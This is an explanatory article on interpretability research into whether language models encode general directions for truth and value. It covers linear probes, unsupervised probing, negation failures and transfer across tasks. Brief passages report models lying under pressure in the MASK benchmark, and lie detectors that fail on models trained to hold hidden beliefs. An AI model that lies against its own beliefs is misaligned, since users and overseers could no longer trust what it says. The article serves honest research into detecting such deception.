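# Whether language models learn general representations of truth and value

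## What a general representation of truth or value would be

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by turning each piece of it into a long list of numbers and calculating with those lists. Researchers have found that a simple calculation on the lists, called a classifier, can often separate true sentences from false ones, and descriptions of kind acts from descriptions of cruel ones. They disagree about what such a classifier detects. The model may have a general representation of truth or value, which stays the same across topics such as geography and arithmetic, and across settings such as answering a quiz and telling a lie. Or it may have many local patterns, each of which matches truth or value only on the kind of text that researchers examined. For truth, researchers have reported some classifiers that work on new material and others that don't.

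### Hidden states, directions and probes

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token is assigned a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "in" also reflect "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

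A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. Its length depends on the model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) mainly compared small open models whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) centred on a large Llama model whose hidden states have 8,192.

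Developers train a language model in two stages. They first adjust its parameters on enormous amounts of text so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for example by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the answers they rated higher. Post-training can change how the model's hidden states are arranged, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

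One can think of a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Projecting a hidden state onto it (multiplying each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the vector and adding up the products) gives a single score. A linear probe computes this score and adds a constant. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study a network's individual layers.

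Suppose that hidden states held only three numbers, and that the model's hidden state is (2, −1, 3) at the end of "Paris is in France" and (1, 2, 3) at the end of "Paris is in Peru". A probe with weights (0.5, −1, 0.2) and a constant of −1 gives the sentence about France

0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 − 1 = 1.6

and the sentence about Peru 0.5 − 2 + 0.6 − 1 = −1.9. If scores above zero count as "true", the probe is right both times. The standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the two scores into probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.13. The probe never sees the words, only the numbers. Its weights define a direction, and if a model's hidden states for true and false statements separate along it, that direction is a truth direction.

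Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes has 2,048 weights and a constant, fitted on 64 labelled sentences. With so many adjustable numbers and so few examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the training sentences by label, whatever the labels mean. So only scores on sentences outside the training set can show whether a probe has found anything related to what the labels mean.

The usual measure of those scores is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three true sentences score 1.6, 0.9 and −0.2, and three false ones score 0.3, −0.5 and −1.9, the true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe can have a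 high AUROC on a new kind of text even when zero is no longer the right cut-off.

Two further techniques change the hidden states instead of reading them. Steering adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, to test whether its output changes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) scaled a truth direction so that adding it would move the average hidden state for false statements to the average for true ones, then measured how far the model shifted towards labelling false statements "TRUE". Concept erasure removes the directions from which a property can be read. In the example with three numbers, removing the part of each hidden state that lies along the probe's weights would leave both Paris sentences with the same score, −1, which is the constant. A new probe might still find truth along another direction, so one common procedure repeatedly removes a direction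 and trains a new probe on what remains.

### Three things called truth

Marks and Tegmark used "truth" in its plainest sense, to mean whether a factual statement is true or false. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false no matter who writes it or why. They set aside similar-looking cases, such as a model that is told to answer incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt. That sentence is false, but the model followed its instructions.

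Whether the model's answer is correct is a different question from whether a statement in the prompt is true. If a model answers "no" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, the statement in the question is false but the answer is correct. A probe applied to the hidden states over the question and one applied to those over the answer could therefore give opposite results and both be right.

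Honesty concerns what the model itself takes to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and as honest if it is the answer that the system's own picture of the world makes most probable. In symbols, an answer y to a question about Y is honest when P(Y = y | what the system observes) is at least as large as P(Y = y′ | what the system observes) for every alternative y′, where P is the probability the system assigns. For example, a model that takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia gives an honest but false answer if it writes "Sydney", and a truthful but dishonest one if a user pushes it into writing "Canberra" while it still takes Sydney to be the capital.

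In practice, too, more accurate models are not necessarily more honest, so accuracy and honesty need separate scores. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first gave each model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. It then asked the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, treated a consistent reply as the model's belief, and counted a lie whenever the statement made under pressure contradicted that belief. Among the early-2025 models in the main comparison, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

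Definitions of lying differ in borderline cases. Ren and colleagues require an intent to make someone believe the statement, though they built that intent into their scenarios and did not check for it in each reply. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats lies as untruths told by a speaker who knows the correct answer. By this definition the reluctant "Canberra" is not a lie, but the formula in the MASK benchmark would count it as one if the intent was present. The narrower term "knowing falsehood" avoids the question of intent. It means a statement that a model makes when the best evidence, or its training, indicates that it takes the statement to be false.

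Herrmann and Levinstein reject the objection that a program trained to predict the next token cannot take anything to be true. They argue that it confuses the goal of a system's training with the means by which the system reaches it. Natural selection, for example, favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about some things in the process. This argument shows that a model could track truth, but not that any model does. The difference matters in practice because, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined" for a model when researchers have no insight into what it assesses as true.

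### Four things called value

Work on value mixes at least as many ideas. The weakest is recognising that a text concerns morality at all. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) called this moral relevance and separated it from moral polarity, which is whether people see something as good or bad. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. Such a probe can flag that a story about a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller concerns morality, but its training labels contain no information about whether the nurse acted rightly. Reblitz-Richardson calls this kind of detection "a low bar".

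To find a direction for whether an act is right or wrong, *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) averaged a model's hidden states over 48 descriptions of good acts and over 48 descriptions of bad ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Scores along this direction correlated with human ratings of 464 other moral scenarios.

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, and it need not be moral. A model might reliably choose writing a poem over sorting a spreadsheet. It might also judge a lie wrong and tell it anyway. Decision theorists start with an agent's preferences and infer its beliefs and desires from them. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this approach would work for language models, partly because models only produced text and did no long-term planning. That reason is weaker now that models work as agents, but researchers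 still need to test whether their choices are stable enough to count as preferences.

In the broadest sense, a general representation of truth or value would be a single contrast between good and bad that covers pleasant words, good meals and correct sums. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an axis, which lined up with the pleasantness of words and almost perfectly with the truth of statements about alphabetical order. Because of an axis like this, a probe for one kind of value can appear to be a probe for another. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to rate sentences for grammar alone, on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages. Human ratings of grammar and morality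 for the same set of sentences were practically uncorrelated.

### Three tests, and why they come apart

A general representation of truth or value should pass three tests. First, someone should be able to read it out of the model's hidden states. Second, the readout should transfer, meaning that it works, without retraining, on data unlike the data it came from. Third, the model should use the representation to produce its output.

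*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines the readout test precisely. A feature is linearly represented at a given layer of a model, for a given collection of texts, if some linear readout keeps the average error over those texts within a stated tolerance. Changing the model, layer, feature or texts may change the result. The survey describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. The model had encoded the board in terms that the researchers had not at first thought to look for, so a failed readout is weak evidence that a model lacks a feature.

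A probe that reads truth accurately on one dataset may not transfer to others. Training a truth probe requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on such statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that tracked one of those properties instead would also score perfectly, and the error would show only on statements where that property and truth differ. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask for what they call uniformity, meaning that a single way of decoding works across subjects. If truth lay along the same line for cities and for numbers but pointed in opposite directions, they would count that as two codes.

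One of the philosopher Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), is that a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses the information in it to perform its task. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a way to test this for a belief, which is to push the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along a direction towards falsehood. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain, it was using that direction to some extent. The test is harder to interpret for truth than for grammar, because true beliefs are as useful to a model that aims to deceive as to one that aims to inform, and the two would produce quite different outputs.

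A direction can be readable in every domain even when there is little sign that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues extracted general directions that separated honest from dishonest, and true from false, across all the kinds of data they tried. When they steered a smaller Llama model along one such direction, its margin in favour of correct answers over wrong ones shrank slightly, by 0.07 on a logarithmic scale. Directions specific to one domain widened the margin by 0.05 on average. These effects are small and come from a single test of factual questions, and the general direction also carried information about flattery that was irrelevant to those questions. Still, if the model relied on the most general direction, we would expect the opposite result. Since the narrow directions improved the margin more, evidence that a model uses a direction is not evidence that the direction is general.

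General representations of truth and value would be most useful in cases that nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues describe a model trained to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that all happen to be right. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two policies give the same answers throughout training and differ only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, so researchers can't tell from even perfect feedback which one the model has learned. A general representation of truth could help because researchers could train a probe on easy cases and apply it to the hard ones. Similarly, a value direction that tracked a model's preferences across many tasks could predict its behavior in untested situations.

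A local probe fails in exactly these cases, and its output doesn't show the failure. The probe in the Paris example turns any three numbers into a score, so it would return a score like 1.6 or −1.9 for a claim about tax law or a calculated lie, just as it did for France and Peru.

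## How a truth direction is found and where in the model it forms

To find a truth direction, most researchers run a model on hundreds or thousands of short statements and save one hidden state for each, usually at the final token, because hidden states at earlier tokens cannot reflect the end of the statement. They then fit a direction to the saved states.

### Fitting a direction to labelled statements

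The simplest method is to subtract averages. If μ⁺ is the average hidden state for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the score of a new hidden state is its projection onto θ. This is the difference of means.

Logistic regression instead starts from arbitrary weights, turns each score into a probability p that the statement is true, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total of −log p over the true statements and −log(1 − p) over the false ones. A confident mistake adds a lot to this total, so reducing it tends to produce weights that keep the two groups apart.

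Marks and Tegmark point out that the direction that best separates true from false statements may not be the one in which the model encodes truth. Suppose each hidden state is a pair of numbers. Truth adds (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one, and an unrelated feature adds s × (1, 1), where s varies between −3 and 3 regardless of whether the statement is true. True statements then lie at (1 + s, s) and false ones at (−1 + s, s). Their averages differ by (2, 0), which is the truth direction. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which cancels s, so every true statement scores 1 and every false one −1. This direction classifies perfectly but is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. The difference of means has the right direction but misclassifies a true statement whenever s is below −1. When the test data resemble the training data, one can correct for this by multiplying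 the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within each group.

The choice of method matters most for steering. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to statements about cities and used them to steer models' verdicts on Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored almost the same (0.58 and 0.55).

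One result from Marks and Tegmark complicates the causal evidence. They also fitted a direction to random text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, with no facts involved. This direction, computed as a difference of means, scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, nearly as high as the truth direction fitted to statements about cities. The researchers could not fully explain this, though truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish translations. The direction classified statements poorly on other datasets, and it did worse than chance on negated statements, where true sentences tend to be improbable. The truth probes were therefore detecting something besides plausibility.

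### Finding a direction without labels

The questions that matter most have no labels, because nobody can check the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the model's hidden state for each version. From every "Yes" hidden state they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" hidden states, and they did the same for "No". This removes the difference that comes merely from the final word. A linear probe then converts the two hidden states into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true. The method looks for weights that minimise the average, over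 all questions, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the second part penalises probabilities near 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. To answer a new question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes" in the first example.

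The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", because a probe with every answer reversed would fit about as well. Burns and colleagues therefore used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test data. They also described a way to choose between the readings without labels, but did not use it for their main results.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A probe fitted only to the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, which Burns and colleagues took as a sign that models may represent truth independently of the task. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one question-answering model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%,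 while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 83%. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, which makes the result weaker evidence of hidden knowledge.

A more basic difficulty is that any property that one version of a question has and the other lacks can satisfy the formula, whether or not that property is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, but that difference may be something else. Also, of the six models that Burns and colleagues tested, only GPT-J reads text strictly from left to right, as today's assistants do, and the method reached just 61.7% accuracy on it.

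### Which hidden states to read

Most of a model's hidden states may have nothing to do with whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark looked for the relevant ones by copying hidden states between two runs of a model. Both prompts contained two statements about cities, each labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for the model to label. The third statement was "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in one run and "The city of Toronto is in Canada" in the other. They copied a single hidden state from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, let the model finish, and measured how far its answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for each token and layer.

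In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of hidden states made a difference. The first was over the city's name, where the model presumably encodes which city it is. The second was over the end of the statement and its full stop, and the third was over the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. At the end of the statement, the model has read the whole claim but has not begun to answer, so the second group is the natural place to look for a truth direction. Later researchers mostly followed Marks and Tegmark in reading the full stop. The 70-billion-parameter model stored information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations, so the right token to read can depend on the kind of statement.

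### Why early probes failed on the word "not"

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trace much of the dispute over general truth directions to a classifier's failure on negated statements. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on hidden states for true and false affirmative statements about several topics, and it told them apart with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into such statements and found that the classifier stopped working. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

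Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe might be tracking close association instead of truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, whether the statement is "Beijing is in China", which is true, or "Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe that tracks association would therefore be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one.

Two coordinates are enough to reproduce the failure. The first is truth, +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is truth multiplied by polarity, which is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The second coordinate behaves like association and has twice the weight of the first in this example.

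| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Peru (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A researcher who has only the affirmative sentences computes (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which is the same direction as (1, 2). This direction separates true from false affirmative sentences perfectly, but it ranks false negated sentences above true ones, for an AUROC of 0 on negated sentences. With all four sentences, the average true hidden state is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), because the polarity-dependent part cancels. The resulting direction classifies every sentence correctly.

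The outcome depends on the relative weight of the second coordinate, k. A probe trained on affirmative sentences gives a true negated sentence a score of 1 − k². When k is below 1, the probe classifies negated sentences correctly. When k is exactly 1, it doesn't separate true negations from false ones, and when k is above 1, it classifies them the wrong way round. So the same model could appear to have or to lack a general truth direction, depending on how strongly the association-like feature shows in the hidden states a researcher reads.

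Bürger and colleagues found this structure in real models. They approximated each hidden state as

topic average + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is the polarity, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P a polarity-sensitive one. They fitted both directions by least squares to affirmative and negated statements on all but one of six topics, and tested them on the topic left out. In layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, t_G separated true from false in both kinds of sentence, while t_P was almost always wrong about negations. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third direction of comparable size. Comparisons of numbers, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated only along t_G.

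*Truth is Universal* compares a classifier built on t_G with ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. On new topics the two were about equally accurate, at 93.9% and 94.5%. On statements with "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data, they scored 75.1% and 70.2%. The largest difference was in role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, such as playing an estate agent selling a termite-infested house. On 104 clear-cut replies, the classifier built on t_G was right 95% of the time and logistic regression 79%. The paper's conference slides give the accuracy on these scenarios as 93.8%.

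When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, they could still separate true from false statements about cities along another direction, but that direction did not work for other topics. A model can therefore have a general truth direction as well as topic-specific ones, and a probe trained on a single topic will mix them.

### How the direction changes with layer, task and instructions

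Bürger and colleagues studied one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four small models, focusing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They used nine tasks, ordered from fewest to most steps needed to check a statement.

| Task | What the statements look like | Where a probe for the task works |
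|---|---|---|
| F0 | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F1 | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F2 | Two statements about cities joined by "and" | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of 2 listed cities are in France | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of 5 listed cities are in Germany | Late layers, less well |
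| F5 | Counts for two countries among 6 listed cities | Late layers, less well |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers, well |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, less well |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers, worse still |

A probe trained on F0 was almost perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards. On F1, its predictions were almost perfectly inverted between layers 4 and 10, with an AUROC near 0, but it transferred well in the middle layers.

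The two-coordinate example accounts for this reversal. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. Variation grows with the square of a coordinate's weight, so this nearly fourfold difference roughly matches the double weight in the example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each direction explained about 33%. In later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in an older model. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated sentences was opposite to the one for affirmative sentences. It was then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it.

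For arithmetic and counting, the truth direction forms at different layers, presumably because the model has to work out an answer before its hidden states can reflect whether the stated one is right. F3 looks like a counting task but behaves like F2, since one can solve it by checking that both cities are in the country. The decline begins when the list has three cities, and lengthening it to five makes little further difference.

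Difficulty also limits transfer. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. The model's hidden states therefore contained a good deal of information about whether the F4 statements were true, but in a form that the F3 probe could not detect. Probes trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3, but these arithmetic results are harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer such problems. If it couldn't, there was no truth value for a probe to find. Harder statements were also longer, which may account for part of the decline.

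Poulis and colleagues then put the instruction "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes at the end of the prompt. For the simple factual tasks, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones in early and middle layers. Differently worded instructions gave nearly the same direction as one another. Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts also improved. In layer 25, probes trained on A1 without an instruction averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2, and those trained on A2 did much worse. With an instruction, the A1 probes averaged 1.0 and the A2 probes averaged 0.96.

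This improvement may arise because the probe partly reads the answer the model is about to give, rather than a clearer representation of truth. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction returned to roughly where it had been without any instruction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the model's answer formed at the end of such a prompt. A probe placed there could pick up that answer, which would take the same form whether the statement was about a sum or a city.

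### Larger models show it more consistently

Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the model caused the failure on negation, which Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed on the probe. In eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They succeeded on four in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, on five in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, and on all six in its post-trained version. In the more capable models, difference-of-means, logistic regression and small neural network probes performed similarly.

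A probe counted as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, so it could pass while making many mistakes. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at only one layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model this was layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues later identified as the point of transition in the post-trained version. Probes at a deeper layer might have passed on more topics. Some of the apparent difference between models could therefore come from how fully the truth direction has formed by the chosen layer in each model.

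Marks and Tegmark found a similar trend when they compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, hidden states grouped by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated for both forms, but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction. In both larger models, probes trained on these number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, even though the two subjects have almost nothing in common.

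The trend seems to continue beyond these sizes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. However, the probes did much worse on models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs.

### Why predicting text could create a truth direction

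A base model must acquire its truth direction in training, even though it learns to predict text without labels for which statements are true. When Bao and colleagues replaced the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with random ones, probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a truth direction forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the rest of the text better.

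One test of the idea used an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the full list of attributes. Whether the first attribute is correct is therefore evidence about whether the second will be.

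The gain from using that evidence can be calculated. Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute. If it also knows that the text is true, it can predict the last token with certainty, and if it knows that the text is false, it should spread its probability evenly over the list. A model that ignores the evidence has to compromise, with a probability of about ρ on the correct attribute and the rest spread evenly. For a very long list, the average cost of the compromise is

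H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per text. That is a full bit when half of the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Training rewards any reduction in prediction error, so even the smaller gain gives the model a reason to track truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a model with a single layer could do it. In a simplified version with all strengths set to one, attention adds the contributions of the first subject and its attribute. "France" contributes −France + Paris, which subtracts the subject and adds the capital that the model has memorised. "Paris" contributes +France − Paris, so the sum for the true pair is zero. When "France" is followed by "Rome", the sum is −France + Paris + Italy − Rome. Nothing cancels, so the false pair leaves a longer hidden state than the true one.

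A linear probe cannot detect this difference in length, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false at this stage. The model then normalises every hidden state, which means rescaling it to a standard length. In the simplified version, hidden states have length √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one. A component that starts at 1 in every text, such as the one that marks a token's position, therefore becomes 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can now separate true from false along a fixed direction. Rescaling also enlarges the scores behind the model's next prediction after a true pair, which makes the prediction more confident, and shrinks them after a false one.

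The model memorised facts before it developed a truth direction. With 512 subjects and 99% true texts, it memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of examples, and at that point it predicted the correct attribute even when the text had begun with a falsehood. A truth direction appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false beginnings. This happened later when false texts were rarer. When there were none, a model that could adjust all its parameters never developed the direction.

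Small models trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences went through the same phases. Large models partly fit this account. In tests by Ravfogel and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the correct final word of a statement about someone's language roughly 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model from false towards true tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training.

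| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, memorisation and the truth direction grew together, without a sudden jump. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation created the direction, which built up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows that text prediction can produce a truth direction, but large models probably form one by a different mechanism.

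The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. Two events from the same article were both marked as certainly not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article that accurately reports two cancelled meetings would add to that count even though it contains no falsehoods.

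In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is just the one that usually follows a subject, and the model tracks whether the current text fits that pattern. This is closer to judging how reliable a text is than to holding a belief. The difference may matter in practice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing probes fail when a model plays a character such as a conspiracy theorist.

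The account also leaves open whether the direction is general. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work, and did not test transfer between kinds. A single signal that a text is unreliable would help a model predict every kind of statement in it, which is a reason to expect a shared direction. But a model could get the same benefit from separate directions for capitals and birthplaces, as long as later layers could read both.

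## Transfer between kinds of truth

A truth direction found with statements about cities might also separate true from false claims about novels, proofs or right and wrong. To test this, researchers train a probe on one kind of truth and apply it to another. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups did this on a larger scale than before. Some reported a single boundary between true and false that holds across tasks, while others reported a separate boundary for each task.

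### One boundary or many

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe classified new answers from TruthfulQA with 82% accuracy but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct worked better, at 63%.

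The researchers suspected that a probe trained on one dataset learns that dataset's quirks, and that more varied training data would make those quirks useless. So they assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, from trivia to news summaries, each with correct and incorrect responses. Some of the incorrect responses were wrong options from multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 wrote many of the others to be convincing but false. After training on 41 datasets, the probe was about 70% accurate on the other eight, which came from three tasks absent from its training data. Asking the model instead was 65% accurate. In Mistral 7B, another small model, the best probe reached 77%. Adding more tasks generally raised accuracy, but using 800 examples per dataset instead of ten made little difference.

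The "hyperplane" in the title is the boundary where a linear probe's score is zero. Accuracy averaged 70%, which is short of what a universal boundary would achieve, and ranged from 59% on one set of general-knowledge questions to 83% on science questions. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 69% to 79%, so some of what separated right from wrong answers was specific to each dataset.

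Liu and colleagues' probe also read the joined outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention mechanism, rather than a single hidden state. They selected the heads that did best on each training dataset. A boundary in this larger space could therefore combine local signals from different parts of the model. They left open whether the model uses the boundary to produce its answers.

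Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied models' own mistakes. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, labeled each answer right or wrong, and trained probes to predict these labels. The probes worked best at the token containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In the post-trained version of Mistral 7B, probing that token instead of the last one raised the AUROC on mathematics questions from 0.74 to 0.92.

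When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets, most AUROC scores were above 0.5. The test was generous because they counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. They then compared the probes with a simple measure of the model's confidence, the lowest raw score (logit) it gave to any token of its answer. In most cases this measure did about as well as the transferred probe. The probes clearly beat it only between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

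Equal accuracy means that the transfer can be explained without a shared truth direction. It doesn't prove that the transferred probes were detecting confidence, since two different signals can be equally accurate.

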